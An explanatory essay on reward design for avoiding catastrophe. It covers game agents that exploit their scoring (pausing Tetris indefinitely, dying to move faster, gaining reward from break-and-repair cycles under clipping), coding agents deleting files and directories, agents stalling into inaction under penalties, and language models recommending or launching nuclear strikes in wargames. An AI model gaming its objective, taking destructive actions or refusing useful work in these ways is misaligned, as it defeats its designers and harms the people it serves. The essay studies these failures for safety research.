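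The console has 2,048 bytes of memory, which hold facts such as the score and the player's position. Murphy assumed that winning always makes some of these values go up. He recorded himself playing, and the program searched the recording for lists of bytes that rise in *lexicographic order*, where a later byte matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. World 2, level 1 therefore counts as later than world 1, level 4. The program's objective combines many such lists and gives the most weight to those that rose most over the whole recording.

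The program plays the game in an emulator that can save any moment and return to it. It keeps 40 candidate sequences of button presses, tries them up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds) ahead, plays the ten frames with the best prospects, and repeats the process.

In Tetris, the player packs falling pieces into complete rows and loses when the pile reaches the top. Murphy's program never completed a row, perhaps because each piece it dropped immediately earned a few points. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program paused the game and never resumed it.

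Pausing probably also counted as slight progress. Murphy points out that in another game, *Bubble Bobble*, some values, such as the position in the music, keep rising during a pause. When the program was in trouble in that game, it paused for about a thousand frames until a promising sequence of button presses came up at random, then resumed and killed three monsters.

This program searches instead of learning from its losses. It takes its objective from the recording, and while playing it adjusts only how often it tries certain button presses. It avoids a loss by running into it in the emulator and then going back, so it needs a perfect copy of the game. It also has to look far enough ahead to see Mario reappear after he dies, because the memory hardly changes before then. In games where the player reappears quickly, the program wasted lives because dying looked like a fast way to move across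 the screen. The Atari agent that gained by dying exploited its scoring in a similar way.

### When declining is better than playing

Suppose that playing gains $G$ if it goes well and loses $L$ if it ends in disaster, which happens with probability $p$, while declining scores 0. Playing is better when

$$(1-p)G - pL > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With $G = 1$ and $L = 100$, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. In the paused Tetris game, the next piece was certain to end the game, so declining was better for any $L$ above 0. To make an agent refuse every risk above one in a million, the designer has to set $L$ to about a million times $G$.

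Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely, largely by writing to their authors. For nine of these, they could calculate the car's total reward for staying parked, for reaching its destination and for crashing halfway there.

Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked. This can easily happen when a car earns reward for distance. If it earns 1 per kilometre and loses 3 in a crash, a crash halfway through a ten-kilometre trip scores +2, so the agent prefers a certain crash to not driving.

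For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated the risk at which driving and staying parked score the same:

$$R_{\text{parked}} = (1-p)\,R_{\text{success}} + p\,R_{\text{crash}}.$$

They converted this into the distance a car would drive per crash,

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{length of a trip},$$

where the half stands for the trip that ends midway. With rewards of 0, 1 and −100 for parking, success and a crash, the car may crash once per hundred successful trips. If each trip is ten kilometres long, that is one crash per 1,005 km.

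Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates acceptable under each reward with those of human drivers, using police-reported crashes in the United States. They estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers, or about 74,000 times the ordinary rate for their age.

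The comparison is rough because one of the rewards was for a racing video game, police reports miss minor crashes, and the calculation leaves out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. But these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The way researchers choose rewards may explain the low penalties. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving instead of results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still finds that researchers pay too little attention to designing rewards for driving.

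Knox and colleagues suggest, with good reason, starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. If a successful trip scores 1 and a crash scores −100, a beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −49.5 per trip, so it learns to stay parked. With enough practice it might have reached one crash per thousand trips, where driving averages about +0.9. With an initial penalty of 0.5, the beginner would average +0.25 and keep practising. It would also keep crashing, so this works only where crashes do no harm.

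Monetary values could help designers set the final penalty. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 and a fatal crash kills one person, the trip is worth taking only if the chance of a fatal crash is below about one in 580,000. But the $11.6 million figure comes from what people would pay to reduce small individual risks, so it offers little guidance for a disaster that kills everyone.

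### Clipped and very large penalties

If staying parked scores 0, the crash penalty in the audit's strictest reward would have to be more than 2,000 times as large to require driving even as safe as a drunk teenager's. Penalties of that size can make training unstable, so designers often *clip* rewards, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the limits are −1 and +1, a loss of 100 becomes a loss of 1, and with $G = 1$ the acceptable risk of disaster rises from 1% to 50%.

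*Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (Agarwal, Hope and Sycara, 2018) describes both problems in a game where a ship attacks a fortress. The learner gained 100 points for destroying the fortress, lost 100 for losing the ship and lost 2 for firing a missile. With these rewards, the learner's value estimates fluctuated so much that training became unstable. After clipping, losing the ship and firing a missile both carried a penalty of 1, so the learner couldn't distinguish a disaster from a routine shot. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the missile penalty to 0.05, which made losing the ship 20 times as bad as firing a missile.

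A bonus also raised the reward for destroying the fortress to 3. If an attack ends with either the fortress destroyed or the ship lost, attacking is worthwhile under the original rewards when the risk of losing the ship is below 50%, and under the new rewards when that risk is below 75%. The bonus did no harm in the game. In the easier version, the best learner beat the average human score even under the original rewards. If losing the ship were a real disaster, the higher tolerance for risk would matter more than the score.

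More recent experiments confirm that large penalties can ruin training. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) varied the weight of a penalty for moving fast in two control tasks, with five training runs per setting. Performance collapsed at high weights, but capping the penalty restored much of it. At low weights, where learning already worked, the cap made no difference. Large penalties from a few very fast movements could dominate the training of the network that estimates value, because it learns by reducing its squared error, so an error of 100 counts ten thousand times as much as an error of 1.

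But capping the penalty removes the reason to avoid further harm once the cap is reached. The scoring in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) deducts points for each fault in a response, up to a maximum total. Once a response reaches that maximum, further faults don't lower its score. An agent scored this way on its actions would have no reason to prevent a second disaster if the first was bad enough to reach the maximum.

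Clipping can even reward an agent for causing damage and then repairing it. Suppose a break lowers the agent's total reward by 0.6 and the repair restores the 0.6 in two equal steps. If clipping limits the size of each reward to 0.3, the break subtracts only 0.3 while the repair still adds 0.6, so the agent gains 0.3 although nothing has changed. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same gain of 0.3 for a cycle of breaking, repairing and checking again. In 57,600 attempts at simulated household tasks, such cycles occurred in 1.2–1.5% of attempts in each of three training runs. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added, so breaking things on purpose did not increase reward overall. The paper still doesn't claim that its reward can't be exploited in this way.

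### Limits on cost instead of fixed penalties

Instead of choosing the size of the penalty, designers can set a limit on how much harm is acceptable. The learner then maximises its reward while keeping the average cost $c$ within a budget $d$. It usually does this by maximising reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - d)\bigr).$$

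$\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls $\lambda$ a learned price, which rises when the cost is over the limit and can fall when the policy is cautious. The textbook also warns that learning can oscillate, and that the learner exceeds the limit if $\lambda$ changes too slowly.

Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 per successful trip, the budget is one crash per thousand opportunities to drive, and the car crashes on five of every thousand trips however it drives. With $\eta = 10{,}000$, the penalty per crash rises by 40 after each round of driving. After five rounds it is 200, and the expected reward for driving is negative, so the car parks. While the car is parked, the penalty falls by 10 per round, and at 190 the expected reward is positive again. From then on, the car drives for one round and stays parked for four. It averages exactly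 one crash per thousand opportunities, so it meets the budget without driving more safely.

Several recent methods are designed to steady the weight on the penalty for unsafe behavior. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts this weight with a technique from control engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The paper reports less oscillation than with earlier methods, though only in simulation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the exact best weight for a fixed policy jumps between zero and its maximum as the amount of unsafe behavior crosses the allowed limit, even when the learner measures that amount perfectly. It proposes a rule that makes the weight change continuously instead.

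A single penalty weight applies in every state, although some states are much more dangerous than others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to set a separate weight for each state. The network can generalise too far and penalise safe states near a hazard. Its weights also respond to violations with a delay, so the method adds a second penalty that responds immediately, which reduces oscillation. Separate weights may not always be necessary, since in the experiments in *EigenSafe* (2025) a single weight grew large enough during training to enforce the safety limits.

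*Position* (2025) argues that designers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements, because a fixed penalty lets the learner trade the requirement against reward. It concedes that constrained training may oscillate or diverge, and that meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it in new cases. But it argues that fixed penalties don't necessarily generalise any better.

A constraint on catastrophes also has the problem that any limit above zero permits some of them. If the limit is zero, the penalty for each catastrophe never falls, but it still rises only after one has happened.

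### Penalties for harmful steps

Rewarding only the outcome gives a learner no signal when every attempt at a task fails. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) adds a second signal for the steps the learner takes. The method is intended for agents that make phone calls or handle accounts for people, which can reach the right result by unacceptable means.

The agent still earns a reward for completing the task, but a program with fixed rules also checks every action. If an action breaks a rule, for example by deleting a whole directory or a database, the agent receives a penalty on the text of that command. It receives a bonus for steps such as running a required test or meeting a condition for the next step. Training scales the task reward separately from these penalties and bonuses before combining them, so that neither signal dominates.

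Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail. One deletes important files and scores −1 for its steps, two do nothing notable and score 0, and one runs the tests and scores +1. The outcome rewards are identical, but the step scores give group-relative advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training makes the destructive attempt less likely even though no attempt solved the task. The step scores also separate careful attempts from destructive ones when every attempt succeeds.

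Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the agent types commands into a real computer system inside a disposable container. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

| | Outcome reward and step signals | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per attempt | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |

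Violations fell by more than 80%, while the difference in tasks solved was well within the variation between runs, so the agent didn't avoid violations by doing nothing. It still averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, which would be unacceptable for an agent working on files that nobody could restore. In simpler, artificial tasks, violations fell from nearly every attempt to almost none, and the agent still usually succeeded.

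A second experiment tested the method where the outcome gave no signal. An 8-billion-parameter model tried to repair real software and solved practically nothing. With the outcome reward alone, it made about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With the step signals, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Some of the increase was inevitable because those actions earned bonuses. The fall in penalised behaviour, such as repeating a failed command, is better evidence that the step signals changed how the model worked, though it still solved no tasks.

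Bonuses help only if the agent sometimes does what they reward. A model trained to prove theorems, where a checker can confirm each step, reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training with progress bonuses and 7.0 without them. In a software experiment, a bonus for each hidden test passed had no effect because none of 156 attempts passed any. In another task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. It never tried this on its own, and every method based only on reward failed completely. After a single demonstration, it learned to succeed every time, even on new examples.

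The penalty has a similar limit, since it would give little signal for a model that rarely breaks the rules. It worked quickly here because the untrained model broke them often.

Penalties without an outcome reward are harmful, because the easiest way for a model to avoid errors is not to try. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap". In the theorem-proving experiments, a model that received only penalties for errors ended with almost no successes in all three runs. In terms of the threshold, $G$ is 0, so no risk of a penalty is worth taking. Li and Shi therefore recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive and penalising specific harmful actions, never a lack of progress. They also recommend pairing each penalty with a bonus for the correct action, and they start training with a few demonstrations of correct behaviour.

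The results need independent confirmation. The strongest reduction in harm comes from a model that could rarely do the task, and the paper reports three runs for its main artificial tasks in one place and five in another. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells phone agents, and an AI coding agent did much of the planning, programming, experiments and writing.

### Harm that a machine cannot check

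The method depends on a program that can reliably detect the harmful step. The rules use only the action and the situation before it, so the program could also block the action before it happens, as the overseers did in the Atari experiments. For an irreversible action, blocking is safer than penalising the agent afterwards. A penalty is still useful because it can teach the agent not to attempt the action when the blocker is gone.

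Neither blocking nor a penalty helps with harm that the rules don't describe. Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand and regard finding them automatically as an open problem. A sequence of steps can also be harmful even if each step is permitted.

In a simulation of airline customer service, an agent had to decide which booking changes were allowed and which of those the customer had asked for. General rules about checking before acting led the agent to stop acting. Rules based on the airline's policies, such as one forbidding changes to basic economy tickets, avoided this. But the agent did worse on average with these rules than with the outcome reward alone, because a change can be allowed and still not be what the customer wants.

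A language model could judge the cases that fixed rules miss. Li and Shi tested this by having the model being trained judge its own actions. In a customer service task with clear rules, the model detected every violation and raised only a few false alarms. But when its judgements served as the training signal, violations stayed at 0.94 per attempt, compared with 0.38 when a fixed rule gave the penalties. In the airline task, the model's judgements predicted failures much better than the fixed rules did, but the agent's performance fell to zero when they served as the reward.

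Designers can also give a model a training signal when a check is inconclusive. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker to test the most common answer to a mathematical problem. If the checker can't confirm that answer, the method penalises it and scores the others by how common they are among the remaining attempts. This works reasonably well for mathematics. But how often a model proposes an action is poor evidence that the action is safe, so an agent that could do irreversible harm should not act when a check is inconclusive.

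## Language models in simulated crises

Unlike most of the learners described so far, the language models in this section did not train on the kind of task that researchers tested them on. They first learned to predict text and then, partly through reinforcement learning, to give answers that people or automatic checks scored highly. When a researcher puts such a model in charge of a country in a fictional nuclear crisis, its parameters stay the same, so a defeat in one game does not affect how it plays the next. These studies therefore test whether avoidance carries over to unfamiliar situations, and give only indirect evidence of how a model learned it. A model that refuses to launch may do so because of books about the Cold War in its training data, human feedback or a hint in the prompt.

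The results also depend on the rules of each game. In several of these simulations, a player can win by starting a nuclear war.

### Payne's tournament

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against itself, for 21 games in total. The seven scenarios include a dispute that allies are watching, a race for minerals and a feared first strike. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run to the 40-turn limit.

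In each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's move, announce an intention and choose an action, which may differ from the announcement. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The 30 possible actions form a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each action has a number used for scoring, but the models see only the action's description. The side whose action has the higher number gains territory, roughly in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins the game.

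The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Each share is out of 14 games, because a model's game against itself counts once for each side.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
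| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

King's College London, where Payne works, announced that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. The paper also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but that category includes every level of escalation from a tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher levels are only threats. A model that went straight from a nuclear warning to a threat against cities would count as having used nuclear weapons.

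Counting the games in which an action occurs at least once also makes rare choices look common. According to a critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11% of the time. Games averaged about 16 turns, and an 11% chance per turn gives about an 84% chance of at least one such action over that many turns.

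Eight of the 30 actions are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

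The rules are a simpler explanation. Concessions have the lowest numbers on the ladder, so a side that makes one loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much. Several scenarios also include a warning that backing down will invite further challenges. Declining was safe in the worked example, where it was worth 0, but here it brought a side closer to defeat.

The scoring is also zero-sum, so both sides can lose only under a rule for mutual destruction, which applies if both choose full nuclear war in the same turn. A side that escalates alone gains territory and can win. Threats against cities also gain more territory once either side has used a nuclear weapon. A model that played well by these rules would sometimes start a nuclear war, whatever it had learned about the consequences of a real one.

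Nuclear threats seldom made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions and after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. They de-escalated after only 4 of 28 actions at the level of tactical use or higher. These rates would be more informative if compared with the rate of de-escalation after turns without a threat.

The choice of models made a large difference. In the scenario where allies were watching, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a game that lasted 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond a nuclear warning.

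### Choosing war and reaching it by accident

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. It did so once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario, where the prompt includes a warning that the side that hesitates faces "total annihilation".

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times through the game's accident rule. Whenever a model chooses a nuclear action, even a warning, there is a 5–15% chance that the game will replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The game tells that model, but not its opponent, that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game, one rung below full war, and a series of tactical strikes in the other, three rungs below. Payne explains this in the main text, although a few footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen full war.

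The forum post objects that accidents only ever escalate and that Payne includes them in each model's totals. The 46 accidents occurred across 18 of the 21 games. If only deliberate choices were counted, the last row of the table would be 0% for Claude, 7% for Gemini and 0% for GPT-5.2.

This correction matters for judging what the models would choose, but it gives less reassurance that they avoid catastrophe. A model that stops one rung below full war still runs a 5–15% risk of it under these rules. If each nuclear action has a 10% chance of an accident, a model that takes ten of them has about a 65% chance of at least one. To avoid full war reliably, GPT-5.2 would have had to stay well below the top of the ladder. After an accident, no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, although the prompts raised the possibility, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate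 aggression.

### Human feedback, training texts or the goal of the game

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in one of six games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. On the last turn of the race for minerals, it justified a nuclear strike by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

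Payne hypothesizes that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters prefer harmless and diplomatic answers, the model may learn to avoid escalation even where escalation would win. Payne thinks this creates a high threshold for escalation, not a prohibition, and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome it. He cites two signs that some restraint remains: GPT-5.2 never chose the top rung, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets.

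He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The hypothesis also has to explain why Claude and Gemini escalated so readily, since their developers use human feedback too. The deadlines don't isolate the effect of time pressure either, because they came with different stories. One deadline scenario threatens the player's government with destruction and adds that "all options must be considered".

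Some earlier evidence supports the hypothesis. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, published a policy brief about a wargame with five language models. The only model not trained on human feedback was the most escalatory and unpredictable. But this was a single model, and models without this training may also be worse at following the rules of a game.

A better test would compare the same model just before and just after the human-feedback stage. Both versions would need enough other training to play properly. They would play the same scenario many times without accidents, sometimes with a deadline and sometimes without one. If Payne is right, the later version should escalate less when there is no deadline, and the difference should shrink when defeat is imminent.

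Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to the texts that models learn from, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that it comes from the goals that games give their players. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the models could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. At first the models set their own goals and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received additional nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

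This is the closest anyone has come to replicating Payne's tournament, but it consisted of only a few runs. Unlike in his design, the models could choose their moves freely and had no set goals, and League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the choice of moves and the goals separately. If the goals turn out to be responsible, the earlier studies' results reflect their rules more than the models.

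### Answers to a single question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has no opponent or scoring. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by international relations experts. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state must choose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which state the model advised, added sentences about the danger to some versions, and asked every version five times with the answer options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers.

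Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because they are per answer rather than per game. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would have about a 28% chance of doing so at least once in a 16-turn game. The rest of the gap may come from the rules, since a model in the benchmark can recommend restraint without losing territory.

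The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with full agreement on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of cases when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect the states' real doctrines. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of nuclear threats or use for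 three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Without answers from human experts to the same questions, it is hard to tell whether any of these rates is high.

The language of the prompt can have a much larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a game about a scarce resource. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its opponent has none. The earlier rounds are fixed, so the model makes only one decision. The prompt presents Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and does not mention civilians or ethics. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 runs.

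| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Even | 93% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

The other two Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini Pro 3.1 when Alpha was winning. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

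The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. Touchent tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Alpha was already winning. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English itself had a large effect, since the rate was only 40% without it.

In Touchent's game, a launch destroys the opponent, wins immediately and brings no retaliation, so it is never a losing move. The game therefore tests whether a model holds back from mass killing when the rules don't penalize it, not whether it avoids mutual ruin. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run even when Alpha was sure to win without launching, which counts against the idea that its restraint gives way only when it faces defeat.

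### When both sides can lose

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a strategy game with a rule for mutual destruction. Two models build mines and armies on a map that each can see only in part. A player can launch a nuclear attack if it has a missile silo, enough uranium and the location of the enemy base. If only one player launches, it wins, but if both launch in the same turn, both lose.

Mutual destruction never occurred in 54 matches between 15 models, and a nuclear launch by one side decided 85% of them. Ricci attributes this pattern largely to the game's rules rather than to successful avoidance. Launches are secret and take effect at the end of the turn, so the first player ready to launch can end the match before the other can respond. Both sides lose only if they happen to launch in the same turn. The latest version of the game warns a player of an incoming attack only if that player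 can currently see an enemy silo. Two of the matches used this version, and the warning never appeared in either.

The scoring also gives the models no incentive to avoid mutual destruction. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1, and both defeat and mutual destruction 0. For a player that is ready to launch, holding back is therefore weakly dominated. If the opponent launches this turn, the player gets 0 whatever it does, and if the opponent doesn't, launching earns the maximum of 3.

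To test whether players avoid mutual ruin, the game would have to score mutual ruin below an ordinary defeat. It would also have to give the victim of an attack time to retaliate, so that attacking is risky.

### Contributing whatever the risk

In October 2026, Huynh, Pham and colleagues published *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a study of language models in the collective-risk dilemma. Unlike in the nuclear games, all players in this game face the same loss. As in the earlier six-player example, each player has 40 units and the group's target is 120, but here players contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. The researchers varied the risk of disaster from 0 to 100%. Above 50%, the group does best if everyone contributes 20 units, and below 50% if nobody contributes.

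Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk when they played with copies of themselves. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing was a loss, which suggests that they were cooperating out of habit. A test at 90% risk alone would not have revealed this, because their contributions would have looked like a sensible response to the danger.

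Prompt wording explains only part of this. The original version calls the loss a "disaster" and hints at an equal split, but neutral wording made little difference. When the researchers stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk.

When asked separately, several models correctly identified whether contributing or not contributing would earn more, and their answers changed with the risk. Their contributions hardly changed, so ignorance was not the main problem either. The learners in Hutter's games of Chicken also had access to all the payoffs and still sometimes ended in disaster.

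The models also adapted poorly to their partners. In some games, the other five players were programs that never contributed. The target was out of reach, so the best response was to keep everything, but no model did. Two models continued to contribute even after the outcome was certain.

A fixed habit of cooperation might still protect well against disaster, since it doesn't depend on estimating the risk correctly. Its weakness showed in groups that mixed two models. If every player contributes exactly 2 per round, the group just reaches the required 120. If one player gives nothing in the last round, the total is only 118 and the disaster can happen. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could absorb the shortfall.

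Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if users kept replacing less successful models with more successful ones. Within a group, whoever contributes least always earns the most, because all members face the same disaster. When the population was a single group of six players, the model that contributed least therefore spread, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, a model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk, because it more often belonged to groups that reached the target. Choosing models by their individual earnings can therefore remove the cooperation that protects everyone, depending on which players each model is compared with.

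### Play-acting, prompts and small samples

A model may treat all of these crises as fiction and a launch as just a move in a game. Touchent presented the decision as part of a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A launch in a game is therefore weak evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise concludes that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation.

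However, restraint in a game is equally weak evidence. The objection would also be more reassuring if models could reliably tell fiction from reality. Somebody could describe a real crisis to a model as an exercise, and the model, like WOPR, might have no way to check.

Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. Payne based his two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He argues that this historical setting alone can't explain his results, because his three models behaved very differently in it. But each model could be drawing on a different part of the same history.

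Models' choices depend on the prompt, which makes it hard to attribute a fixed tendency to any of them. GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. It never went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns against itself, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its benchmark answers, and launched in all 90 English runs of Touchent's game. These differences partly reflect the rules, since only Touchent's game guarantees victory to whoever launches. Claude Sonnet's change from 40% to 0% is more worrying because only the language differed, not the rules or the situation. A model that had fully learned the lesson would hold back in both languages.

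The samples in the long games are small. Claude never reached full nuclear war in Payne's 14 games, but a model with a 19% chance of doing so in each game would also avoid it in all 14 about one time in twenty. The tournament therefore can't establish that Claude is less likely to reach full nuclear war than Gemini, which chose it once. More games would narrow the range of plausible rates, but League and Dawson point out that repetition doesn't remove a bias present in every run. A thousand games with the same rules would show precisely how a model plays under those rules, but not whether the model or the rules caused the escalation.

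New models also come out faster than researchers can study them. Payne expected new versions to replace his three models soon, and by June Ricci was using GPT-5.5. The percentages may not apply to newer models, but the problems in the games' design don't depend on the version. For example, a new model that played Ricci's game well would still have good reason to launch first.
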